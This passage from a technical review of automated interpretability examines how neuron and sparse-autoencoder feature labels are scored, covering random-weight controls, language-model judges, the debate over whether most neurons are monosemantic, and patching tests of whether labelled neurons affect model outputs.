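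Average precision was 0.64 and average recall 0.50, for an F1 score of 0.56. Labels paired with random neurons scored zero, so the real labels did contain information, but they were often wrong. For example, a neuron labelled "days of the week" was active on a sentence about Wednesday and on one about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence, but not on one about Thursday. Labels with higher simulation scores did not have higher F1 scores (the correlation was −0.1). This is weak evidence that the two scores are unrelated, because the simulation scores in the sample varied little, all falling between 0.8 and 1.

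Simulation scores miss such errors because of how the test passages are chosen. Bills and colleagues used ten per neuron, five with the strongest activations and five at random. Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron that is active only on "2000" but has the label "years 2000 and 2001". The label's precision is 0.5. A simulation would reveal the mistake only if one of the five random passages happened to contain "2001". If one passage in a thousand does, the chance is

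$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^5 \approx 0.005,$$

so the faulty label would get a perfect score 99.5% of the time.

Using only random passages is a harder test, and *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports much lower scores for it than for the usual mixture. SAE features still scored better than the alternatives in the paper, especially in early layers. However, a rarely active feature may not be active in any of the random passages, and then the test can't score its label.

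A label's score also depends on how strong an activation must be to count. Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero. If only activations above 5 counted, recall in the example would rise from 0.43 to 1, because the slow smile and the slow-cooked lamb would no longer count. Precision would stay at 0.6. Someone who thinks weak activations have little effect on the model will find low recall much less worrying, and this disagreement comes up again in the debates of 2026.

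Labels can be ambiguous, and scoring them doesn't remove the ambiguity. One GPT-4 label reads "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which may or may not include question marks. More than 30% of the labels contain the phrase "related to". A tester has to decide what such a label covers before calculating its precision, and a broad reading can give a different result from a strict one. Huang and colleagues suggest that a formal notation, such as a programming language, might work better than English.

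### Labels for networks with random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested label scores in the same way that other researchers had tested saliency maps and probes. They trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. (Korznikov and colleagues instead kept the model and randomised part of the SAE.) A 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 wrote labels for 100 features from each SAE and then scored them by fuzzing.

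Heap and colleagues used three kinds of randomised model. The first had random values for all its weights, drawn to match the mean and variance of the trained weights. The second kept the trained token embeddings and had random values elsewhere. The third was the model before its first training step. As a further control, they took the trained model and replaced its token embeddings with fresh noise at every position, so the same word had a different embedding each time it appeared.

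In the largest model, the AUROC scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed near chance. The trained and randomised scores were further apart in small models, such as the one with 70 million parameters. That fits an earlier study by Bricken and colleagues, in which label scores distinguished a trained one-layer transformer from a random one.

A label can be correct even though the network has learned nothing. Random layers preserve much of each word's identity, which is also why probes did well on randomised networks. An SAE trained on these layers can therefore learn a feature that is active only on "slow". The label "the word 'slow'" is accurate and easy for a judge to apply, so it scores well.

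To see whether this was happening, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. If $p_t$ is the share of a feature's total activation that falls on token $t$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t.$$

A feature that is active only on "slow" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one whose activity is divided equally among four words has an entropy of 2 bits. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later features respond to more abstract properties. In the randomised models, it was generally lower and did not rise in this way. Entropy can't replace the label score, though, because it can be high for meaningless features as well as abstract ones. The noise control had high entropy throughout.

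Heap and colleagues acknowledge that the labels for a randomised network may be perfectly faithful. Such a network does perform a simple computation when it passes on information about its input, and the SAE may describe that computation correctly. Even if the individual labels are correct, their average score isn't evidence that an SAE has found what a model learned in training.

Another reply is that the result may be specific to language. Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs recovered much more meaningful structure from transformers trained on chess than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that words already divide text into rare and meaningful pieces, so a network can get interpretable features from its input. In chess, no single symbol in the record of a game corresponds to a useful concept such as a fork by a knight, so a network has to compute it.

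### Language models as judges

Simulation, detection and fuzzing all use language models, but they check the models' answers against recorded activations instead of relying on a model's opinion of the label. A poor judge will therefore usually just give a good label a lower score than it deserves. Agreement between language models and people matters more when there are no recorded activations to check against, such as when judging whether a phrase fits a label or whether a label is specific enough.

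Huang and colleagues checked GPT-3.5's test sentences by hand and found that over 95% were valid. Most of the mistakes involved labels about spelling, because GPT-3.5 processes text as tokens and has no direct access to the letters in them. For those labels, they used a simple program instead of GPT-3.5.

Models and people agree less closely when they rate quality. *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone* (Quiles-Ramírez, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) used a small version of GPT-5 to rate explanations of image classifications from 1 to 5 on nine criteria, such as whether every claim was visible in the image. Three researchers rated 192 of the same explanations. The rank correlation between the model's ratings and the average human ratings was above 0.60 on six of the nine criteria, including 0.656 for whether an explanation named features that distinguish the chosen class from the others.

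A correlation of that size is enough to compare large groups of explanations, but the judge and the human raters would still often disagree about which of two explanations is better. A rank correlation also can't show whether the judge gives higher scores than people do overall. These explanations described pictures that the raters could see, and agreement may be lower for neuron labels, where the evidence is a list of text fragments.

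When the same language model writes and tests labels, as GPT-4 did in Bills and colleagues' study, it might understand more from a vague label than another reader would, because it would interpret the label the same way both times. The label would then be less useful to people than its score suggests.

### The claim that most neurons are understandable

Low scores for neurons were one reason researchers turned to SAEs. Many neurons seemed polysemantic, meaning they responded to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neurons for unrelated concepts. In Anthropic's 2023 study of a one-layer model, the rater could not form any hypothesis about the typical neuron.

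Nick Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that this was mostly a misreading. Cammarata works at Goodfire and had started the OpenAI project that produced the GPT-4 labels. He counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two "poles". From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

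The best-known example is a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers had long cited it as proof that networks mix unrelated concepts, but Cammarata now describes it as a detector of V shapes. A vague enough description might fit any two things, so the description should also predict cases that nobody used to write it. This one does fairly well. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026), the neuron also responds to V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes lower its activation. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (2026) adds that it responds to pool tables but not to a dobermann's face.

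Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures in language models to neurons coming to respond to more things during training. For example, a neuron that first detected the letters "iy" later also detected "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". To someone who examined the neuron only at the end of training, "iy" and "do it yourself" would look unrelated.

The 90% is not directly comparable with the 1.7% of neurons that the OpenAI project found interpretable in 2023, although some coverage compared them. As Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *I Can See Everything* (2026), the two figures concern different models and different standards. For a closer comparison, Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata used current AI tools on GPT-2 XL, the model from the 2023 project, and found one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons. Sampling error is about four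 percentage points either way, so the rise from 1.7% is far too large to be due to chance. It may partly reflect a looser standard, because "one main meaning" is a judgement about a neuron, whereas the 2023 figure depended on the scores of automatic labels.

Cammarata agrees that the percentages depend on the thresholds, above all on how many weak activations to include. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* activates strongly on the ship and weakly on other voyages and steam engines. According to IBTimes UK, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that the essay defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. Chris Potts, one of Huang's co-authors, regards the essay as little more than a hunch, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). *Media Monitor* also quotes an estimate by Jacob Hilton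 of the Alignment Research Center that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models.

The audits alone would not settle this dispute, because they rest on judgements of what counts as one thing. A companion paper the following month supplied tests with definite answers. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, had AI agents experiment on neurons of the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and write descriptions of them. They then tested the descriptions in three ways:

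- **Detection:** Given a description, a judge could tell whether the neuron would be active in a passage with 95% accuracy, when the alternative was random text.
- **Simulation:** A language model predicted the neuron's strong activations token by token from the description. Putting these predictions in place of the ablated neuron repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired.
- **Writing new text:** Text written from the description activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

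The detection result is the weakest of the three, because random text is easy to distinguish from text that causes strong activations. A judge could reach the same accuracy with the label "complaints about pacing", since the test might never include a phrase like "a slow smile". The text-writing test better addresses the problem with BERT's neuron 221, because it does not depend on which sentences a dataset contains. But it shows only that the description fits some very strong activations, not that it covers all of them.

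Tigges and colleagues also argue for concentrating on strong activations. When they removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each pass through the model, its prediction error on text rose by only 2.9%. If the model barely uses a neuron's weak activations, a label loses little by leaving them out. But the 2.9% is an average over ordinary text, so removing weak activations could disrupt a rare behaviour without raising the average much. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

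Other groups have reached compatible results. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that the neurons in a model's feed-forward layers describe its computation as sparsely as SAE features do. Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026) found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once. This claim is narrower than Cammarata's, because a neuron could still contribute unrelated concepts in different texts.

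### When a feature is active and what it does

A label such as "complaints about pacing" describes which inputs activate the feature, but not how the feature affects the verdict. Even a feature with a perfect label may have no effect on the verdict.

Huang and colleagues tested the GPT-4 labels for this as well. Suppose some neurons have labels about years. The experimenters give GPT-2 XL the prompt "The year after 2023 is", but replace the values of those neurons with the values they have when the prompt mentions 2000. If the neurons carry the year that the model uses, it should answer 2001. They ran such tests for numbers, verbs, times and places, which together cover about 27% of the labels. For comparison, they replaced the values of random neurons and of neurons whose activity closely tracked the relevant words in the test prompts.

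On most tasks, patching the neurons with the best-scoring labels changed the output no more than patching random ones. Choosing neurons by labels about numbers worked better than choosing at random, but much worse than choosing them by their measured activity.

The labels were not the only reason for this failure, since even neurons chosen by their activity had to be patched in large groups. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons that best tracked the concept produced about 80% of the effect, but that 20% is still hundreds of neurons. Huang and colleagues found no task in which patching a single neuron changed the answer as predicted. A label for one neuron may therefore be accurate and still explain little of the behaviour that depends on many neurons together. Nanda has a similar worry about the newer work. Hindustan Times gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects, which could play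 a part in a dangerous plan when it is active together with a neuron for socks.

Tigges and colleagues' simulation test comes closer to measuring a neuron's effects, because it puts the predicted activity back into the model. It shows that a description captures much of the activity the model depends on. But the description need not mention the neuron's effect, because if the predicted activity is right, the rest of the network will respond correctly even if nobody knows what that response is. To identify the effect, Tigges and colleagues also trace which later neurons use each neuron's output.

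Labels can instead be based on the output. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* studies neurons that promote a particular next token, and names them by that token. Cammarata found that this approach can explain activity that seems random when only the input is considered. The *Titanic* neuron was sometimes active on passages that had nothing to do with the ship, so it seemed to have a second, unrelated function. In many of these passages the next word was "boat", which the labelling tool had missed because it used only the preceding text. Ablating the neuron on those passages and measuring the probability of "boat" would show whether the neuron helps the model predict the word.
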